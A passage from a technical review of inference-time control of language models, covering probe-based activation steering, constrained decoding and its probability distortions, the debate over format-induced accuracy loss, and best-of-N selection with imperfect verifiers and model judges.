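Their probes were also a poor basis for steering. They predicted only whether an answer would be wrong, not which answer was right, and they did so weakly, with AUROCs of 58 to 73 percent. In most of the models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. The smallest model, which answered 13 percent of the questions correctly, probably lacked most of the facts. Even random disturbances usually turn a few wrong answers into right ones, so with a correction rate of exactly zero,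 the steering may hardly have changed the answers.

Basu and colleagues had slightly more success with the medical messages. Their best method steered along the difference between detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it did no better than a random direction. Half of the misses were scoring errors, so some of the corrections may only be changes in phrasing. The counts also exclude the benign messages, where steering towards alarm could do harm.

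#### Steering towards a particular answer

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to identify the answer itself. A knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and a prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the prediction probe's scores into line with the knowledge probe's. Leaving out the constants, the change is:

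h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (W_kᵀ h − W_pᵀ h)

W_k and W_p contain the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, with one column for each option. The last bracket is the difference between the two probes' scores, and the terms before it convert it into a change in the activations. The correction therefore differs for each question, whereas ordinary steering adds the same direction every time.

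The table shows the percentage of right answers when KAPPA changed six layers. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, here in multiple-choice form.

| Model and test | Unaided | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
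| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6 | 77.7 | 85.8 |

On several tests of scientific and medical knowledge, the knowledge probe was hardly more accurate than the model, so there was little to correct.

KAPPA shows that changing a model's activations can correct a good share of its errors without changing the weights. It is less clear that this brings out knowledge about each question. The probes were trained on labelled questions from the same test, so they could also have learned what its right answers have in common. The right option is "undetermined" in about half of the BBQ questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option only 13 to 27 percent of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. Choosing it more often would raise the score even without a better grasp of each question.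 Most probes did not work well on other tests, which fits this explanation, although some carried over between similar tests.

The gains were also small when the model wrote its answers freely. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the same model picked the right option 47.8 percent of the time, and editing its activations with KAPPA raised this to at most 49.6 percent. Letting it write its own answer without any options helped far more, bringing accuracy to 91.6 percent.

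### What a causal test has to show

A model's activations may contain information that has no influence on its answer. The network computes its activations from the prompt, so they retain much of the prompt's content, relevant or not. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth without error, but steering along that direction at low strengths had no consistent effect on the answers. This result does not rule out an effect at higher strengths, so a good test has to cover a wide range.

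If the direction matters, the answers should shift as predicted, shift more as the strength increases, and shift much less after an equally large change in a random direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses this design with yes-or-no questions and compares how often each kind of change reverses the answer.

Such a test can show that a direction influences the answer, but not that the model can use the information to be right more often. A strong enough push towards "yes" would change every "no" to "yes", including the correct ones. To show that steering makes stored knowledge usable, an experimenter has to apply the same procedure to every question without consulting the answer key, and the procedure has to correct more answers than it spoils. The questions should also be ones the probe wasn't trained on, preferably from a different test.

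When steering fails, the experimenter needs to check that the software works and that the direction has any influence at all. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, made both checks with Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. The study targeted errors on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten runs, so there was little doubt that it could answer them. None of 29 steering set-ups produced a real gain in accuracy on a test of 1,273 questions. The same software did change how often the model refused requests. Erasing the direction associated with the errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

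The model's answers therefore depended on something along that direction, but steering the model along it did not correct them. Liu found that the direction overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu suggests that steering disturbs the computation the model needs for the task.

These errors were still control deficits, because taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the test by 7.4 points. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since another kind of help may work. A probe can also help without steering, for example when software uses its output to decide whether to force a tool call.

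#### Editing the reasoning instead

When a model reasons in writing, changing the text may influence it more than changing its activations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three examples they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the wall blocked the way.

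The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice of move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where the probability was at least 95 percent. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6 percent of the time. Steering the activations produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases at best.

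Okcu and colleagues point out that their edits gave little control over the move, but that this doesn't prove the model ignores the information in its activations. The added sentence named a particular move, whether or not it was a good one. Its effect shows that the written reasoning can redirect the model, but a harness designed to choose better moves would still need a way to identify them.

### From small open models to leading ones

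Outside researchers can read and edit activations only in models whose weights they have. The models in these probe experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had 8 billion or fewer. Most of the experiments also asked for short answers without extended reasoning, which is not how people usually run the leading models.

The gap between knowledge and answers may shrink as models grow. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues' knowledge probe was 22 points more accurate than Qwen3 4B's own answers and 14 points more accurate than Qwen3 14B's. Lehmann and colleagues likewise found that larger models made better use of their own numbers. But even the largest of these models are far less capable than the leading ones, so the trend may not hold for those.

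The best evidence for leading models comes from the Wikipedia questions, which require no access to activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, still failed to recall some facts they had encoded. The questions tested recall of encyclopaedia facts, which is simpler than applying an unusual rule or keeping track of a long procedure.

Failed corrections in small models are weaker evidence about stronger models, because a weak model may have several problems at once. When Goel and colleagues had models redo the faulty step in their arithmetic problems, the share of cases in which the probe detected a mistake fell from almost all to between 32 and 39 percent, but the final answers did not improve to match. These models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, so removing the mistake often left them with a problem they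 could not solve. The same repair might have helped much more in a model that reliably solved the correct versions.

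## Enforcing the output format during decoding

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. It acts on the probabilities the network assigns to the next token, whereas steering edits the network's activations. Developers use it mainly when another program has to read the output, because one missing bracket can make that program fail.

The usual format is JSON, which stores data in named fields, as in {"x": 5}. A schema specifies which fields an output must have and the type of each field's value.

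### How constrained decoding works

Before the run, the software converts the schema into an automaton, a set of states and the tokens that lead from one state to another. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object with a single whole-number field called x. The first state allows only an opening brace. Later states allow the field's name, a colon and a digit, and after the digit the model may write another digit or the closing brace.

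Each step of generation then runs as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up the tokens that the current state allows.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token and moves to the state that this token leads to.

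If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and α is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the new probability is:

q(t) = p(t) / α if the state allows t, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model would begin its answer with "The" 90 percent of the time and with an opening brace 5 percent of the time. If only the brace is allowed, α is 0.05 and the brace's probability rises to 100 percent. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that a low α does damage, because after a few forced tokens the model is continuing a text it would rarely have written.

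An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth, so for programming languages the software runs a parser alongside the model. The model's tokens often end in the middle of a word, which complicates parsing. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model has written "bv", all three are still possible, so the software allows "a", "l" or "o" and blocks "x". The lexer tracks progress within a word, and the parser moves on only when the word is complete.

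Ordinary masking does not guarantee a finished output, because a model can keep opening new braces, each of them allowed, until it reaches its token limit. Dang and colleagues prevent this by also blocking any token after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining tokens.

The method adds fairly little generation time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a JSON constraint made generation 1.05 to 1.27 times slower. How the method affects the answers is a more important question.

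### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking checks only whether a token can still lead to some valid ending, however unlikely that ending is. Suppose a model opens its answer with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. Without masking, it reaches a valid ending 10 percent of the time after A and every time after B. Both openings can lead to a valid ending, so with masking the model still opens with A 60 percent of the time and is then forced to end validly.

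Letting the model run freely and discarding the invalid answers would produce a very different mix. Valid answers that open with A make up 6 percent of all runs, and those that open with B make up 40 percent, so A's share of the valid answers is 6/46, or 13 percent.

| Answer | Free run | With masking | Free run, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, opens with A | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Valid, opens with B | 40% | 40% | 87% |
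| Invalid | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is what probability theory calls conditioning on validity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for it. Let h be the chance that the model, left alone, will end validly from a given point. The conditioned probability of a token t is then:

p(t) × h(after t) / h(before t)

In the example, h is 0.46 at the start and 0.1 after A, so A's probability becomes 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 0.13. Masking treats h as the same for every allowed token.

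The distortion can be larger. Özgü and colleagues take a format that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model gives all 32 five-digit binary strings equal probability, conditioning on the format gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because half of all runs start with 0, and the mask then allows only 0s.

Discarding invalid answers gives exactly the right mix, and in the example with A and B it would take about two runs per valid answer. When valid answers are rare, it takes far too many runs. Computing h directly is also impractical because it involves every possible continuation, so Özgü and colleagues estimate it. They collect 1,000 free outputs for each format, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token. The resulting distribution is four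 to five times closer to the conditioned mix than masking is, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and the method takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

### What a decoder can guarantee

A decoder can enforce any rule that a program can check using only the text generated so far. It can ban the letter "e" by blocking every token that contains one, or restrict an answer to whole numbers between 0 and 999. It can count words and allow the text to end only after the fiftieth, which would rule out the 48-word near misses in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. The last sentence might then stop abruptly, though.

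Such rules sometimes correct the content of an answer as well as its form. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked models to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B's accuracy was 53.6 percent when the final answer only had to be in JSON, and 71.0 percent when it also had to contain exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and fixing the length changed its answer to "oyaa". The failure was one of control, because the right letters were already in the model's working. Some of the other gains came only from removing spaces from answers like "h e n e", which is closer to correcting a scoring artefact.

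Constrained decoding cannot guarantee that a statement is true or relevant, or that the model has chosen the right function. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Enforcement made every output valid. For example, it fixed every case in which two models had written receipt prices as text instead of numbers. On a task that required a web search and an email, however, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without enforcement, because the schema required only at least one call. A developer could write a schema that requires both calls, but would first have to work out that the task required both. Llama 3.2 1B did make both calls under one of the two decoders, but its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

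Verma found the same limit in a larger test of function calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote all their calls in valid form, and enforcing the format did not change their accuracy of about 55 percent. When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral-7B still called one 54 percent of the time.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

Several studies from 2026 measured whether enforcement makes models worse at the task itself, and their conclusions conflict. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, conclude that most of the loss comes from asking for a format, before the decoder enforces it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that constraints do not make models worse at the task under certain assumptions. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss and that the request causes almost none. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, reports large losses from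 enforcement in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The table compares accuracy when the prompt only asked for the format with accuracy when the decoder enforced it.

| Study and models | Task | Room for reasoning under enforcement | Asked | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models | Mathematics, science, logic | A field inside the format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama3-8B | School arithmetic | A field inside the format | 42.1% | 71.8% |
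| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | School arithmetic | Schema not printed | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | School arithmetic | Schema not printed | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Ray, three models up to 1.7B | Short made-up problems | None | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Calendar entries | None | 91.5% | 48.0% |

#### The theorem and its assumptions

The proof is short. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by α, which is never more than one. Over a whole answer of T tokens, the right answer's probability therefore changes from P to:

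P / (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_T)

This can't be less than P. In the example with A and B, masking likewise makes neither valid answer less likely. If the answer that opens with B is right, masking leaves its probability at 40 percent, whereas conditioning would have raised it to 87 percent.

The result holds when the prompt is the same, the reasoning before the answer is fixed, the constraint allows the right answer, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Without the last condition, the result can fail. Suppose the invalid answers in the example, which make up 54 percent of the total, all give the right number in an ordinary sentence, and both valid answers are wrong. A lenient scorer would then give the free runs 54 percent and the masked runs zero.

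Nguyen and colleagues say that applying the constraint to the reasoning as well can help or hurt performance. In their tests, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

#### Strict and lenient scoring

The scoring rule explains why Llama3-8B gained 30 points in one study while the six open models in another gained nothing. Nguyen and colleagues reject answers in the wrong format. A program could read 58.7 percent of Llama3-8B's answers without enforcement and 99.9 percent with it. Dividing accuracy by these shares gives 72 percent accuracy among readable answers in both cases, so enforcement made more answers readable but not more accurate. Some of the rejected outputs were complete JSON objects inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept, so part of the gain corrects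 a measurement artefact.

Lee and colleagues give credit for a right answer in any format, so better formatting doesn't in itself raise the score. Enforcement increased the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. The rest were probably too long to finish, which masking alone doesn't prevent. Their original scoring program searched for the final answer and missed many right ones in structured outputs. When a language model judged the mathematics answers instead, the measured loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

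Ray scored the same outputs under a lenient rule and a strict one that also required the output to be usable. On the short problems, enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent under the lenient rule, but only from 12.0 to 11.0 percent under the strict one. The effect varied among the three models. SmolLM2-1.7B gained from enforcement, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 12.6 points even under the strict rule.

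#### The cost of asking

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues also let the models answer in any form. Without a required format, the six open models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, averaged 61.5 percent. Requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX in the prompt lowered the average by about 4 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. They found a significant loss in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the loss already appeared when the prompt only requested the format.

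The likely cause is that the models reasoned differently. Structured answers were shorter than free ones 71 percent of the time, typically by 162 tokens. Switching to structured output most often turned a right answer into a wrong one where the length changed most. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because harder questions may also change the length more.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. With the output format enforced in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 71.8 percent when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 77.8 percent when it reasoned freely and then wrote only the answer in JSON.

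Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed no worse on average when asked for a format, so structured output does not inevitably reduce performance. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, which may well show no loss either.

#### When enforcement itself does damage

GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of harm from a decoder. On mathematics, enforcing an XML format lowered its accuracy by 59 points, while only asking for XML lowered it by less than 3. Under enforcement, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. Enforced JSON did not cause this problem, and the older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML prompt well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training covered enforced JSON but not other formats. The theorem does not rule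 out this harm, because the constraint applied to the reasoning as well as the answer.

Verma's result for Llama-3.1-8B, a loss of 25.3 points, is harder to explain. A model that is only asked for JSON can work through the problem first and add the JSON at the end, but it can't do this if the decoder requires the first character to be a brace. A schema with no field for reasoning could therefore explain a large loss, but Qwen3-8B scored 93.9 percent under the same schema, which would be remarkable without any written steps. The schema may have left some room for reasoning that Llama failed to use. The loss is probably real, since it comes from five repeated tests of 200 problems, but its cause is unclear. An earlier run in the same project showed a false effect of 27 points because Qwen3-8B reasoned at length in the free condition and reached its token limit before answering.

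The calendar test result is the most puzzling. The model turned 200 meeting requests into JSON with a date, a time, a duration and other fields. All of its outputs were valid even without enforcement, so a decoder that allowed every valid output would have blocked almost nothing. Yet accuracy fell from 91.5 to 48.0 percent with enforcement. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the duration, as when a request for 30 minutes became 180.

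A loss like this means that one of the theorem's assumptions failed. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have been stricter than the program that judged validity. For example, a decoder can require one field order or spacing style when the schema accepts others, which prevents the model from writing the text it otherwise would have. Ray did not test this, but did find that SmolLM2's accuracy under enforcement depended on which of two software packages was used. A developer who sees such a loss should therefore suspect the decoder before the model.

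### Well-formed wrong answers

On Ray's short problems, enforcing the format made practically every output valid, but 88.9 percent of the outputs were valid and wrong. Invalid formatting cannot explain these wrong answers. They may reflect a capability limit, or the format may have interfered with reasoning that would have produced the right answer.

Letting the same model reason first and format afterwards can separate the two. Reddy and colleagues give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. When the schema had room only for the answer, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. It had done the first step but had no room to write out the second. When it could write a free draft before filling in the schema, it correctly answered 14.

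The same procedure raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 15.2 to 39.0 percent while still constraining every final answer. Ray found a similar but smaller gain in four small models, from 26.8 percent with an answer-only schema to 40.7 percent when the models reasoned first.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to less distortion, because after a draft the model is more likely to choose the required brackets and field names by itself. The draft also gives the model more tokens to compute with, which may matter more when the schema has no room for reasoning. Testing a draft of irrelevant text followed by the same schema would help distinguish these explanations.

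The formats tested by Lee and colleagues already had a field for reasoning, so extra room to reason is less likely to be the whole explanation there. They let each model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Most of the open models regained the accuracy they had without any format. A few rose up to 8 points above it on science questions, so the second call probably did more than copy the answer. Switching on extended reasoning produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points but worsened 11 combinations.

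Because the weights did not change, the failures that disappeared were control deficits, which the format had helped cause. But even with a free draft, the 1-billion-parameter model got 61 percent of the arithmetic problems wrong. Separating reasoning from formatting removed a little over a quarter of its errors, so the rest must have another cause.

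## Choosing among several answers with a verifier

Constrained decoding can block a malformed answer but cannot detect a wrong number. In another form of control, usually called best-of-N selection, the model generates N complete answers (N is the k in pass@k) and a verifier chooses which one to submit. An item adds to the generation-verification gap when at least one of the N answers is right but the verifier chooses a wrong one.

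In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed public data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. On average, 27 percent of the attempts at a problem were correct. With more samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose to 98 percent, but the share solved by majority voting, which submits the most common answer, levelled off near 43 percent. More samples don't help majority voting when the model's most common answer is wrong.

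### How far an imperfect verifier can go

Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none.

A single answer is both right and accepted with probability a = tp. It is accepted at all, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N independent answers is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted answer is right with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

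success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success can never exceed a/s. The table shows the results for a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Answers drawn | pass@N, p = 0.2 | Selected answer right, p = 0.2 | pass@N, p = 0.01 | Selected answer right, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 8.3% |
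| Unlimited | 100% | 69% | 100% | 8.3% |

With only one answer to check, the verifier slightly hurts performance, because it rejects some right answers and the system has no other answer to return. Iyengar found a larger loss for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Filtering a single attempt through a model-based verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

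Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 here. If p is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69 percent. If p is 0.01, they rise only from 1:99 to 9:99, or 8.3 percent. Drawing more answers does not raise this ceiling, because it adds right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. To reach 90 percent when p is 0.01, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

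When successes are rare, then, a low f matters much more than a high t. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier's accuracy by t − f, known as Youden's index. The verifier in the table has an index of 0.8. A much stricter one with t = 0.3 and f = 0.001 has an index of only 0.3, but at p = 0.01 its ceiling is 75 percent. However, it accepts only about one answer in 250, while the verifier in the table accepts one in nine.

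### Exact checkers

A program that checks an answer against a puzzle's rules can have an f of zero, but its usefulness depends on whether it checks the rules that matter.

Software tests often fall short of this. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate was consistently higher for models that were better at programming, presumably because their wrong programs were closer to being right. A developer therefore has to measure f again after changing the model.

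Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives, but a model that translates the problem into Lean may write the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Swapping "there is" and "for every" turns this into the claim that for every point y in the set, the function is at least as large at some point x as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y.

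Such mistakes are common. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean compiled 87.2 percent of the statements an AI agent translated, but two judge models accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. The first test run in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) produced five files that compiled without errors because they were empty. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's conditions for accepting a headline proof. The formal statement must match a trusted version, the file must build cleanly, the proof must be of that exact theorem, and an independent program must check it.

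Under these conditions, even a rare success is good evidence of ability, but it is little evidence of reliability. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions, with versions in Lean, to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. It put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

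### Judges that share mistakes

Most tasks have no exact checker, so developers use another model as a judge, or a reward model trained to score answers. Iyengar tested eight judge models on answers to MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1 percent of the right answers and 50.7 percent of the wrong ones, so t/f was only about 1.8.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge independently has a 40 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of nine judges will accept it 27 percent of the time. But if 40 percent of wrong answers fool every judge and the rest fool none, the majority will still accept 40 percent of wrong answers. Voting can even raise the error rate, since a wrong answer that fools 60 percent of judges will get past a majority of nine 73 percent of the time.

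On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate to 95.5 percent for right answers and 53.4 percent for wrong ones, so the ratio of the two, t/f, fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, taking the majority of nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. Developers therefore have to test whether repeated checks help on their task.

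Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that language models and specialised grading models made errors in the same places.

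Stronger judges do better, but the accuracy they can reach is still low when correct answers are rare. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions to hard physics questions without seeing the reference answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, accepted 96 percent of the error-free solutions and 17 percent of those with a wrong final answer. By the formula, a verifier with these rates could reach 59 percent accuracy on a question with p = 0.2 but only 5.5 percent with p = 0.01.

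Some tests make judges look better than this by giving them the reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did so, the eight models caught far more of the solutions with wrong answers, which they could do just by comparing final answers, but they showed no sign of getting better at finding faulty reasoning behind right answers.

#### What happens with a longer search

Many systems submit the answer with the highest verifier score instead of picking among the answers the verifier accepts. A larger N then gives the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly.

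Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, demonstrated this with a toy task of finding a hidden program made of four arithmetic operations, such as doubling or squaring. They scored a program by the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. Running each candidate and choosing the best raised this share from 8 percent with one candidate to 83 percent with 2,048. Choosing with a simple learned scorer, based only on which operations a program contained, worked best with about 512 candidates, and the share fell to 10 percent with 2,048.

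The scorer was deliberately crude, and in a larger version of the task its results levelled off instead of falling. Results with the exact check were also bound to improve, because it used the same test inputs as the final score. The experiment therefore shows that a longer search can make a learned verifier's choices worse, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Combining weak verifiers

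Verifiers with different weaknesses can work much better together than alone if the system can estimate which ones are reliable. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, combines 33 judges and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. It gives more weight to those that seem more accurate, and it estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another. If two verifiers make mistakes independently, agreeing more often than chance would predict suggests that both tend to judge answers correctly. Weaver also needs a rough estimate of the share of answers that are right, which it gets from labels for 1 percent of the questions.

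The table shows the percentage of right answers when Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered each question 100 times. The average also includes two tests of general knowledge.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| The model checks its own answers | 78.1 | 43.1 | 66.9 |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
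| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| pass@100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver shrinks the generation-verification gap from about 20 points with majority voting to about 4, without changing the model's weights. At first sight, this suggests that most of the model's errors came from missing inference-time control.

This conclusion doesn't follow for the multiple-choice questions in GPQA and the general knowledge tests. If one of the 100 attempts picks the right option by luck, a group of verifiers with the relevant knowledge will select it, and the success then comes from the verifiers' knowledge. Giving the same verifiers randomly chosen options would show how much they contribute.

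The gains may also depend on the data. Iyengar used publicly released Weaver scores to choose among Llama 3.1 70B's answers. The highest-scoring answer was correct for 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems but about 43 percent of a wider set of GPQA questions, where a single judge did better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver has trouble with a set of olympiad problems for which correct answers are rare, as the formula would predict.

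### A model checking its own answers

Self-checking takes the fewest resources of any kind of verification and is usually the weakest. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers in general. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written.

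A model may miss its own errors because they are hard for any checker to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it.

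Some models also gain little from a second check because they have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A lack of improvement from a second check is therefore poor evidence of a capability limit.

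How much a verifier helps also depends on the task. Sudoku takes a long search to solve, but a finished grid is easy to check. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, verification helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Right answers without a valid derivation

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) examined how often a system can select right answers and whether the reasoning behind those answers is sound. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on geometry solutions and had it answer 441 hard problems 16 times each. Each problem described its diagram in words and had a numerical answer.

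The model was right in 24.2 percent of single runs, and its pass@16 was 68.9 percent. A vote in which a trained verifier weighted each answer was right on 38.0 percent of problems, compared with 33.6 percent for a plain majority vote. Going from 8 to 16 answers raised coverage by 8.6 points but the accuracy of the weighted vote by only 0.1. The system mostly failed when right answers were rare:

| Right answers among the 16 | Weighted vote is right | Highest-scoring answer is right | Random pick is right |
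|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| Two | 13.5% | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| Three or more | 75.6% | 67.7% | about 46% |

When only one answer was right, the weighted vote did slightly worse than picking at random, because a wrong answer that appears several times gets more total weight. Taking the highest-scoring answer avoids this problem but still usually fails.

For each of 195 problems on which the model had produced the right number at least once, Yue and Qu then took the right-answer solution that the verifier scored highest and had GPT-5.4 audit its derivation. They did not tell GPT-5.4 which answers were right. It classified 12 derivations as supported by the given facts, 181 as invalid and 2 as uncertain. Typical faults were using theorems whose conditions did not hold and making up relations between parts of the figure.

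The auditor may have been too strict. About 12 percent of its rejections involved features of the diagram that the text did not fully specify, and it rejected all 195 wrong answers it checked. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but only eight of those were rejections. Even so, most of these derivations could be sound only if the auditor were wrong very often.

Stronger models can do far better. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 154 had the right final answer. Physicists and AI models found a false step in 24 of these 154, or 16 percent, and only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of the two addressed whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its argument was about the amplitude.

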